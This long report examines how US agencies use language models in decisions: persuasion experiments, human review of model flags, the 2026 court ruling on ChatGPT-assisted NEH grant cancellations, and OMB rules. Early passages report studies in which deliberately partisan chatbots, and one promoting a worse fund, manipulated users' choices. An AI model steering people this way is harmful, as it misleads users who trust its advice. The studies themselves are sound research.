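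In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover city funds among four services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for participants whose model was biased toward the opposite political side.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans' services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
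| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

If the fund were $100 million, the Democrats would have moved about $8.4 million out of education and welfare. For both parties, the changes in education were clearly different from those of participants who used the neutral model, but some of the other changes were not clearly different.

Opinions also moved in another task, in which participants discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives tend to support, both Democrats and Republicans became less favorable after talking to the liberal model than after talking to the neutral one. On topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral model moved both groups to the left, and the liberal model had no further effect.

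Only about 54% of the participants who used a biased model recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that those who did were influenced less. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI shifted somewhat less in a few comparisons. Both results are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

The experiment shows that a model deliberately made partisan can sway people. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary model, with its milder lean, would do the same, and it measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Nobody appears to have replicated it directly. The study in which four models divided national social budgets had no human participants, so it is not a replication.

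A later experiment found a similar effect on financial choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one plainly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting it as a bank's chatbot and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence.

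For an agency, the risk is probably greatest when officials discuss priorities with a model, such as how to rank acceptable grants. A model that only returns a one-word flag has less opportunity to persuade them.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct a model's mistakes, a reviewer needs:

- the source file, not only a summary of it
- enough time to read it
- enough expertise to recognise a wrong answer
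- the authority to refuse the model's recommendation
- the knowledge that a model produced it, and ideally the prompt.

Reviewers may need more than formal authority to override a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that doing so should not harm their careers, even where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish. It also recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong.

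Reviewers may not know that a model was involved, because officials often adopt chatbots on their own. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found that public sector workers largely adopt generative AI individually rather than through their institutions. A manager may therefore not know that ChatGPT drafted a colleague's memo.

McDonald, the humanities endowment's acting chair, had the expertise to spot bad rationales, but he didn't know that ChatGPT had written them, and in practice he had no authority to refuse. If he had known, he could have asked for the prompt and objected to the question in it, but DOGE's staff could still have overruled him.

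The Veterans Affairs staff who vetted flagged contracts had enough expertise to correct the false contract values. It is less clear that they had enough time or authority. ProPublica obtained an internal email, written before the tool existed, that told staff who objected to a cancellation to "go up your chain". It is also unclear how much the staff vetting the contracts knew about how the tool worked.

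### Should an agency read every flag or audit a sample?

If a model flags 10,000 cases and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes about 1,670 hours, or about 42 weeks of full-time work for one person. To finish in the 30 days that the February 2025 order allowed for reviewing grants and contracts, an agency would need about ten full-time reviewers.

Ten minutes is enough to review a one-paragraph grant description but not a long contract. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,057 humanities grant descriptions marked as DEI would have taken about 176 hours, or a little over two weeks for two people. Asylum caseworkers took about 49 minutes to review a transcript even with the summary tool, and at that rate 10,000 cases would take nearly 8,200 hours.

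Reviewers who read every flag won't necessarily correct the wrong ones. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 flags are wrong. If reviewers accepted 8% of these, the rate at which the cadets followed wrong advice, 320 wrong flags would remain. If they accepted 70%, roughly the share of easy questions that caseworkers got wrong after a wrong suggestion, 2,800 would remain. The two rates come from very different tasks, but they show how much the number of remaining errors depends on the reviewer.

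An agency could instead audit a random sample. Suppose the 10,000 flags came from 100,000 files. Reviewers read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged files without seeing the model's answers, and find 120 wrong flags and 6 cases the model missed. The table compares this audit with reading every flag, assuming for simplicity that reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Reading all 10,000 flagged files | Auditing 600 files |
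|---|---|---|
| Time at ten minutes a file | about 1,670 hours | 100 hours |
| Wrong flags corrected | 4,000 | 120 |
| Missed cases found | 0 | 6 |
| Estimated total of missed cases | none possible | about 1,800 |

The estimate of missed cases is rough because it rests on only six cases, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 800 to 3,900. The agency could not get even this rough an estimate from the flagged files alone.

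An audit does little for the people the model wrongly flagged, since 3,880 of the 4,000 wrong flags would remain. If someone could lose a grant or a benefit because of a flag, a person should read the file before the agency acts. It still makes sense to do the audit first, because if it finds that 40% of flags are wrong, the agency can fix the prompt and rerun the model before anyone spends 1,670 hours on the results.

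Magesh and colleagues report that federal and state quality teams already check a random sample of eligibility decisions for unemployment benefits every quarter. Where a model flags claims for quick payment, the same teams could also sample the claims it didn't flag.

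## What can US courts do about a decision made with a model?

If nobody inside an agency corrects a wrong flag, the person or organisation it harmed may be able to sue. A US court will usually start by asking who had the power to decide, whether they decided for a forbidden reason, and whether the agency can explain the decision, rather than whether the model was accurate. In her May 7, 2026 ruling on the humanities grants, McMahon answered the first two questions at length but left the third undecided because of a dispute over which court may hear it.

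She ruled without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds, one of which has little to do with ChatGPT.

### Who had the power to cancel the grants?

Officials who act without legal authority act "ultra vires", Latin for "beyond the powers". Courts seldom accept an ultra vires claim when no statute authorizes the lawsuit. The plaintiffs had to show that Congress had not barred review, that they had no other adequate way to obtain review, and that the officials had plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear prohibition.

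The NEH's statute does not bar court review. The usual alternative is a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, but the APA covers only agencies. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE only gave advice and was not an "agency" under the freedom of information law, whose definition is broader than the APA's. McMahon would not let the government take that position and also argue that the plaintiffs should have relied on the APA.

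On the last point, she found that Congress had given the power over grants to the NEH's chair, who acts with the advice of a national council, and had given DOGE none. The president's orders could not give DOGE that power, since a president can direct how officials use their existing powers but cannot create new ones. The orders directed DOGE's teams to advise agency heads.

The government replied that McDonald, the acting chair, had made the decisions, and he testified that he "was the final decider". But he could not explain why Fox's list kept a grant for 200 new entries in an online encyclopedia of Virginia and cancelled other grants. The NEH's research director had told grantees that "this was not an agency decision". McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf".

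This ground would have been just as strong if Fox had picked the grants by hand. It is probably weakest on the requirement of a clear prohibition, because the statute doesn't mention DOGE. McMahon reasoned that having no authority at all is worse than misusing some, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that it had "strictly limited" such claims. An agency could also avoid the problem by having an official with the legal authority make the decision. McMahon did not have to consider a case in which such an official willingly signs a list that a model produced and nobody read.

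### Did the government punish a viewpoint?

Viewpoint discrimination is government action that burdens speech because of the opinion it expresses, and the First Amendment almost always forbids it. The government may choose its own message, but when it pays for private speech, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the speaker's opinion, even if nobody had a right to the money.

The court therefore had to decide whose speech the grants paid for. It considered the program's history, who the public would think was speaking, and how much the government controlled the content. The NEH's terms let grantees hold the copyright in their work and require a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily the agency's. McMahon concluded that the speech was private.

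She then had to decide whether the government had cancelled the grants because of the viewpoint they expressed. She treated DEI as a viewpoint, following a federal appeals court in California that had described DEI's message as "the exclusion of historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable". The evidence included the prompt, the spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and Cavanaugh's admission that no DEI-related grant could be kept. The government also conceded in writing that it had ended grants because it perceived them as related to DEI.

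The government's main defence was that it need not subsidise every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has let the government exclude abortion from a family planning program and let Congress deny a tax subsidy for lobbying. McMahon found both cases different because Congress itself had set those limits. In the NEH's statute, by contrast, Congress asked for work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE had also taken back grants already awarded. She accepted that a new administration may choose different priorities for future grants, within the statute and the Constitution.

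The prompt is weaker evidence of viewpoint discrimination than the ruling suggests, because it would also have flagged a book attacking DEI. When the government funds speech, it generally has more freedom to exclude a subject than to exclude one side of a debate about it. McMahon called Fox's question "a purely ideological filter". She seems right about DOGE's purpose, but the president's order and DOGE's public promise to fund "non-DEI, pro-America causes" are better evidence of it.

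McMahon held that this ground depended on DOGE's belief that a grant expressed a disfavoured idea, whether or not the belief was correct. She cited a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly thought he supported a candidate for mayor. The scholars editing Roman laws were therefore protected even though their work had nothing to do with DEI. They did not have to prove that ChatGPT had made a mistake, and the government could not have used the model's accuracy as a defence.

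McMahon also found that DOGE had penalised grantees for a perceived association with President Biden. The First Amendment claim for grants not marked as DEI depends on this second theory, which looks more vulnerable on appeal because a historian who wins a grant through expert review has not joined anything, and new administrations often revise their predecessors' spending. She answered that the government may not act on a political association even if it is only perceived. If an appeals court disagreed, these grantees could still argue that DOGE lacked authority.

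### Did the government sort grants by race, religion or sex?

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give people equal protection of the law. How closely a court examines a classification depends on the trait it uses. For race, ethnicity, national origin and religion, the government must show that the measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. For sex, it must show that the classification is substantially related to an important aim. The appeals court that covers New York also applies a heightened test to sexual orientation. For most other classifications, a rational connection to a legitimate aim is enough.

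The government asked for this test, the easiest to pass, arguing that it had not used protected traits. But Fox's search terms, such as "Tribal" and "Gay", named protected groups. McMahon also found hundreds of cases in which a protected trait was the only reason ChatGPT gave for a "Yes". One rationale was "The book explores a Black-led project." Fox endorsed several such answers under oath.

The government said it wanted to reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merits of any grants, or that any grantee had displaced a better applicant. She held that the cancellations failed even the most lenient legal test.

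Fox's prompt did not mention race. ChatGPT supplied the racial reasons, and Fox copied them into the spreadsheet. ChatGPT's explanations may not show what produced its labels, but that mattered little here because DOGE used the explanations as its reasons. If Fox had asked only for "Yes" or "No", the plaintiffs would still have had his search terms and testimony, but much less evidence about individual grants.

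McMahon treated sorting projects by the race of the people they study as a racial classification, which the government could contest on appeal. It could argue that equal protection concerns the race of the person who is treated worse, and that a filmmaker of any race could have held the grant for the Colfax documentary. The plaintiffs could reply that the government may not count race against a project, whoever proposes it.

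### Was ChatGPT responsible for the classifications?

The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own.

McMahon compared this excuse to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers without meaningful review, and Fox had defended some of those answers in his testimony. She added that courts punish lawyers whose briefs contain false citations generated by AI, even though those lawyers could make the same excuse.

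Under her rule, a model's classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once the government adopts them in its official actions. This seems correct, because otherwise an agency could avoid constitutional limits by handing a decision to software, and would have a better defence if its staff checked the output less. A more careful review would not have helped the government on this point, since an official who reads a flag and agrees with it has plainly made the decision.

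The rule is easiest to apply when an official copies a model's label into a list. It is harder to say what an agency adopts when a model's summary leaves something out. In the earlier example of the cook who quit to care for her father, the adjudicator who relies on the summary never sees the fact that would have changed the result. The agency is still responsible for denying her claim, but a court has no classification to examine.

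### How the plaintiffs found the prompt

When the grantees sued in May 2025, they did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. The record still contained nothing about ChatGPT that July, when McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations. She thought then that the plaintiffs had not shown they would probably win on their argument that DOGE lacked authority. They later won on that argument with evidence that the government handed over after the July ruling.

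A court reviewing an agency's decision under the APA uses the administrative record, meaning the materials the agency considered. The 27 documents the government first produced did not identify the criteria for choosing grants or the people who applied them, and none came from DOGE. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the record must include everything the decision-makers had considered "directly or indirectly", and ordered the government to complete it.

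The dispute continued for another two months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs said the government had refused to search DOGE's records. The government then claimed that some documents were privileged, and it missed a deadline. In February 2026, McMahon ordered it to produce the documents by the following Monday, even if that was a public holiday. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, which were the first to describe the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete.

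The plaintiffs also questioned the officials under oath and posted videos of the testimony on YouTube, including Fox's explanation of how he had used the model. The government asked the court to have the videos taken down. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that McMahon first told the plaintiffs to withdraw them, but refused the government's request after a hearing, partly because the testimony concerned officials' public duties.

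Most people whose files a model has sorted could not do the same. The case required national organisations with lawyers, a judge willing to issue repeated orders, and about ten months between the first complaint and the motion for judgment. The plaintiffs also had a reason to sue before they knew about ChatGPT, because more than 1,400 grantees had lost their money within three days. A person who receives a single refusal may have no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

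### Keeping prompts and outputs

If the record includes everything that officials considered directly or indirectly, it should include a model's output whenever they relied on it. The output makes little sense without the prompt. An agency that expects to defend its decisions should therefore keep:

- the prompt, including earlier versions whose results officials saw
- the text the model received for each file
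- every output, including those from repeated runs
- the name and version of the model
- a note of what the reviewer read and changed.

The earlier versions would show whether an official had tried different wordings until one gave the desired answer.

In the humanities case, the spreadsheets containing ChatGPT's answers survived, but other evidence did not. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's description of the plaintiffs' motion, Cavanaugh had used it to send DOGE's leaders weekly scorecards of cancelled grants. He testified that he had first sent such updates by email, which preserved copies.

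The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages, and McMahon refused. The loss had not harmed their case, since they had won without the messages. For the most severe sanctions, such as presuming that the lost messages would have hurt the government, the plaintiffs also had to prove that officials meant to deprive them of evidence, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

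The same rule would probably apply to a deleted chatbot conversation, so the threat of sanctions gives officials only a weak incentive to save one. Agencies have another reason to save their prompts, because a court reviewing a decision under the APA generally judges it by the reasons the agency had at the time, and an agency that has lost the prompt may be unable to show what they were.

### Would a model's answer count as a reason?

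Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must have examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and given a satisfactory explanation. It can't offer a new explanation once someone sues. The test is fairly lenient, because a judge who would have decided differently must still uphold a reasonable decision.

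McMahon explained this rule but did not apply it to ChatGPT's answers. If she had, a bare "Yes" would almost certainly have failed, because it gives no reason for the result and Fox could not say how the model interpreted "DEI".

A label with a generated sentence is a closer case, because an official can read the sentence, check it against the file and adopt it as the agency's own reason. The sentence then has to support the decision. The sentence about plastics companies and building codes would not, because it never connects them to DEI. The one about the Colfax massacre describes the project, but it would not explain why a film about Black civil rights "promotes" anything.

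The amount of text the model received would matter too. The agency had the full applications on file, but DOGE used only a short description of each project. A court could hold that DOGE had failed to examine the relevant data, even if the model interpreted the descriptions accurately. An agency that used a tool it knew was often wrong would have a similar problem.

Another risk is that a model can write a fluent explanation for almost any decision, including one officials already made for a different reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the explanation contrived. As McMahon notes, the Court wanted "genuine justifications for important decisions". If officials want to cancel every grant from the previous administration and then ask a model why each one is wasteful, the model's answers are not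 the genuine reasons for the cancellations, even when they are true.

### Why the court did not decide the APA claims

The obstacle is the Tucker Act, which sends contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to reverse a decision. The government argued that cancelling a grant is essentially breaking a contract, so the whole case belonged there.

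The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in two emergency orders in 2025. In the second, which concerned health research grants, Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote. She thought an ordinary federal court could probably review the policy guidance behind the cancellations, but probably not the cancellations themselves. The writers' group among the humanities plaintiffs conceded that such orders "appear to foreclose" its APA claims.

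McMahon held that her court could hear the constitutional claims and the claim about DOGE's authority because they did not depend on the terms of any grant. The plaintiffs won on those claims, so she left the APA claims undecided. Grantees may therefore have the most trouble using the APA, which deals most directly with unexplained decisions. This difficulty mainly affects grants and contracts. People challenging a visa refusal or a benefit decision usually face other obstacles.

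### What the grantees won

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices and send written notice of the ruling to every affected grantee. The government may not give the money to anyone else because of those cancellations, or cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. The order covers the plaintiffs and a class of other grantees, about 1,400 in all.

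But she did not order the NEH to pay anyone immediately. If an agency still won't pay, a grantee may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot hear the case while another suit over the same facts is pending. The NEH can also still end individual grants on lawful grounds.

A remedy is also less useful when it comes late. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant to write about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Her grant was due to end on April 30, 2026, a week before the ruling.

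The government has appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Until that court rules, McMahon's reasoning may persuade other judges but does not bind them, even in her own district. If the Second Circuit upheld only the finding that DOGE lacked authority, the grantees would keep most of what they won, but her rule about a model's classifications would matter much less in practice.

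### How other courts have treated grant cancellations

Other courts are divided on parts of her reasoning. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges on the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, seemed sceptical when they heard a nonprofit's request to block cuts to its education grants. They questioned whether the cuts were viewpoint discrimination and whether the group had ruled out spending on DEI in future.

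Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the ruling, because judges sometimes press hardest on the side they end up supporting. The two cases may also differ. A grant for a history book clearly pays for someone's speech, whereas an education grant may pay mostly for services. A court could therefore protect the book grant and still let the government stop paying for a training program.

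A Massachusetts judge has ruled that the government can't end grants it has already awarded solely because of the president's current priorities. This ruling avoids the question of viewpoint. Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports the decision and her refusal to suspend it during an appeal. The government argues that it is likely to win that appeal (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*). If her view prevails, grantees whose awards were cancelled only because of a new priority won't need to prove anything about a model, because the cancellation would be unlawful even if the model had applied that priority perfectly.

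Two appeals court rulings in August 2026 show how far judges will go to protect grant money, though neither depended on the use of AI. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that one court barred a mass freeze but said that agencies can't be forced to pay out the grants. *Appeals court upholds injunction blocking EPA from axing $20B in climate grants* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that another ruling kept $20 billion in climate grants protected from cancellation, though the government could take that dispute to the Supreme Court.

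### What if the prompt had been neutral and the model merely wrong?

Suppose the NEH uses a model to check whether each of 1,400 grantees has filed a required financial report. The model misses the report in 60 files, and the agency cancels those grants.

If DOGE had made these decisions, the grantees would probably still have won, because it had no authority to cancel grants for any reason. That argument would fail if the chair had made them. McMahon notes that such a claim needs more than "mere legal or factual error". The First Amendment claim would fail too, since no grant would have been cancelled because of anyone's opinion. But if the agency had checked only grants from the Biden years because they were Biden's, McMahon's reasoning about political association could still apply, even if the prompt was neutral.

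That leaves the APA, under which the 60 grantees would have a strong argument, because the reports were in the files and the agency's explanation was false. But they might have to bring their cases in the Court of Federal Claims as ordinary contract disputes, and they would find it harder to sue as a group. McMahon allowed a class action because DOGE had treated everyone according to one policy, so that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". Here the whole dispute would be about whether the agency was correct, and a court might need to check each file. A grantee's quickest remedy would be to send the agency another copy of the report.

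A model's political lean would be harder to challenge in court than a criterion officials told it to apply or a simple mistake. Suppose officials ask a model to score grants for "public value", and without their knowledge it gives lower scores to projects on subjects that one party favours. Under McMahon's rule, the scores count as the government's own. But the First Amendment test also depends on why officials acted, and these officials did not mean to punish anyone's opinion. The claim would be stronger if they had kept using the model after researchers warned them about the lean, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

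Courts could treat race differently. If the model wrote that a project had low value because it "focuses on one ethnic group", and an official adopted that reason, the agency would have used an explicit racial classification, and strict scrutiny would apply whatever the official's motives. If the model gave only a number, the plaintiffs would have to show that the scores disadvantaged one group and that officials intended this. They could show the disadvantage by changing only the group in the files and rerunning the model, provided the agency had kept the prompt.

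## What rules must US agencies follow when they use a model?

Courts can act only after someone has lost a grant, a job or a benefit, but the executive branch has rules for preventing such losses. The two most important are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI of any kind. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of the LLMs agencies buy.

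M-25-21 and M-26-04 both appear to be still in force. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied M-25-21 in August 2026, and an inspector general assessed an agency's compliance with it in September. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

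### What counts as high-impact AI?

M-25-21, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
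- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact when the model's output is a principal basis for a decision. They include screening job applicants, deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud, monitoring social media for law enforcement and assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country.

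An agency can rebut the presumption by having an official explain in writing to its chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and by publishing a summary. OMB can ask to see the explanation, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

The memorandum does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, because OMB does not count it as AI. A keyword search like Fox's "Detection Codes" would therefore not be covered, even if it made many errors. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements.

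Much of this approach predates the current administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Biden memorandum had separate labels for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. M-25-21 merged the two labels and changed the test for applying them. According to FedScoop, roughly 16% of federal uses had one of the old labels in 2024, and 12% had the new one in 2025. The number of labelled uses still rose, from about 340 to about 430, because the inventory grew so much. Part of the fall in the share is due to NASA adding hundreds of research entries.

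### What must an agency do before and after it deploys a tool?

For each high-impact use, M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices:

- **Testing:** the agency tests the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If it can't inspect a vendor's model, it can submit queries and check the outputs.
- **Impact assessment:** it writes down the tool's purpose, data, costs, expected benefits and effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
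- **Monitoring:** it keeps testing after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible.
- **Training:** it teaches staff to interpret the output and manage the risks.
- **Human oversight:** it provides oversight that suits the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- **Appeal:** it gives people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- **Feedback:** it lets users and the public comment, again where appropriate.

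Even a modest test would have exposed errors like the repeated $34 million contract value. But OMB sets no maximum error rate. An agency must have a plan to stop using a tool that does not perform at "an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is.

None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used a model, which weakens the right to appeal. The cook whose summary left out her sick father could appeal the refusal of her claim, but she would not know to ask what the summary had omitted. Oddly, OMB asks agencies to give more notice during a pilot, when people should be able to opt in or out if possible.

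Agencies had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, 270 days to write a policy on generative AI and a year to apply the minimum practices. Since the last deadline, April 3, 2026, they have had to stop any high-impact use that does not comply. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time and some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. Some of these changes may have been honest corrections. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. They often explained that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test that Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called "extremely narrow".

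An agency can also skip some of the minimum practices for a use it has labeled high-impact. Its chief AI officer may waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These requirements limit waivers, but the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

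### When is a hiring tool high-impact?

The rules for a model depend heavily on whether its use is labelled high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri hire a federal employee*, and OPM thought agencies were using too little AI because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously. In its memo of August 27, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (OPM, 2026), it advised them that four kinds of use are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer and analysing past hiring.

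The controversial use is supporting the evaluation of applicants, which includes screening résumés and summarising candidates. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. OPM says this presumption does not hold if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision, because the AI's output is then not a principal basis for that decision. OPM applies similar reasoning to tools that recommend rejections or score and rank people.

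OPM calls the test for high-impact use "functional, not formal", so an official's signature alone does not keep a use out of that category. A use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the model's outputs without reviewing the applications, or if an official's reason for rejecting someone merely restates the model's. For résumé screening, OPM also wants outputs that point to the supporting documents and enough sampling to justify relying on them.

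Suppose two offices each receive 500 applications and use the same model to mark who meets the minimum qualifications. In each office, it marks 60 applicants as qualified. In the first office, a specialist reads all 500 applications at ten minutes each and records her own reasons, which takes about 83 hours. In the second, a specialist reads only the 60 and finishes in ten hours, and the other 440 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications. Under OPM's test, the first office's use is probably not high-impact and the second's is.

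This distinction is sensible, but it makes the exemption easiest to justify where the model saves the least time. The first office will be under pressure to work more like the second, and its written determination will stay the same unless the agency revises it. OPM tells agencies to revisit a determination if an audit finds that the review isn't working. However, many reviewers accept wrong suggestions without realising it, so an agency can't assume that its reviewers are independent just because they are supposed to be. The minimum practices, including testing and monitoring, could show whether reviewers are independent, but they no longer apply once the agency has decided that the use is not high-impact.

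FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the memo's clear instructions were generally a step forward. But he objected that the safeguards may not cover a tool that summarises and recommends candidates, even if it has a large effect on who gets hired. OPM's assessments are only advice. Each agency makes its own determination, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with OPM's guidance.

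The AI interviews for Tech Force began the following month and seem to fall under the presumption for pre-employment screening. The government could treat them as an exempt pilot or argue that managers decide independently of the summaries. It is unclear which it did, if either.

### Would the grant, contract and résumé tools have qualified?

The minimum practices came too late for all three cases. DOGE built the Veterans Affairs tool in March 2025. OMB issued M-25-21 on April 3, the last day Fox sent termination notices to humanities grantees. ICE's résumé tool went wrong that autumn, when agencies still had months to comply. The Biden memorandum evidently did not stop DOGE, although it was formally in place until April 3.

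The table applies the current definition as if the same events happened today.

| Tool | Effect on a listed interest | Principal basis for the decision? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on humanities grants | Civil liberties, access to a program | Yes, for many grants | High-impact |
| Veterans Affairs contract tool | Patients' health and safety | Depends on the staff's review | Arguable |
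| ICE résumé tool | Terms of employment, public safety | Apparently, until staff checked by hand | High-impact, if it was AI |

In the humanities case, ChatGPT's output was fairly clearly a principal basis for the decisions, because a "Yes" was final in practice. OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, and the output could still count if the government argued that the real basis was the wish to clear out Biden-era awards. DOGE's disputed legal status would probably not matter, because M-25-21 covers AI that anyone uses on an agency's behalf.

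In practice, someone at the NEH had to know about the tool before the agency could classify it. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, so he could not have asked the agency's chief AI officer to do so.

The contract tool is harder to classify because a company's wish to keep selling to the government does not clearly fall under any of the listed interests. But some of the contracts protected patients, such as the one for maintaining ceiling lifts, so a tool that recommends cancelling them plainly affects health and safety. Under a functional test like OPM's, the department's defence that staff reviewed every decision would succeed only if those staff read the contracts and had their own reasons for deciding.

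The output of ICE's tool seems to have determined which recruits took the short course until staff began reading résumés by hand. That affects the terms of a federal job and also public safety, because the recruits were going to make arrests. But if the tool merely searched for the word "officer", it was not AI by OMB's definition, so the memorandum would not apply and the tool would not need to pass the tests required of a more sophisticated one.

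### The order on "woke AI"

M-25-21 contains little about politics. Agencies must consider civil liberties, including free speech, in an impact assessment, but OMB does not ask them to compare error rates for political groups. President Trump addressed political bias in an order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs that developers built according to two principles.

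Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully. It should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

To be ideologically neutral, a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

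The order's one example of a dogma is DEI, which it also describes as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. This is a strange way to introduce a neutrality rule because it takes a side in the dispute the rule is meant to keep out of the model. OMB left out the example when it restated the principle in M-26-04.

There is still a good case for such rules. A single model may serve tens of thousands of officials, most of whom can't see how its developer trained it or what standing instructions it receives. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because of how its developer had trained it. Most models also lean left on political questionnaires. Whichever party is in power, a government that buys these models has a legitimate interest in asking how their developers trained and instructed them.

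However, the neutrality principle may not cover all of a model's political lean. Its ban on partisan judgments applies to what developers do intentionally, and a model can pick up a lean from its training text without anyone intending it. For that kind of lean, an agency would have to rely on the broader statement that models should be neutral, which is much harder to test.

### How does an agency judge whether a model is neutral?

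*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), the formal title of M-26-04, sets no pass mark and requires no government test. The agency judges compliance from what the vendor discloses. It must at least ask for:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- the model, system or data cards, which summarise matters such as training, risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
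- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

If an agency decides that it needs to know more for a particular use, it can ask what the model's standing instructions are, what kinds of output its filters block, what changes the developer made to satisfy foreign regulators, and how the model performed on bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. New contracts must include the principles. OMB also tells agencies to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model.

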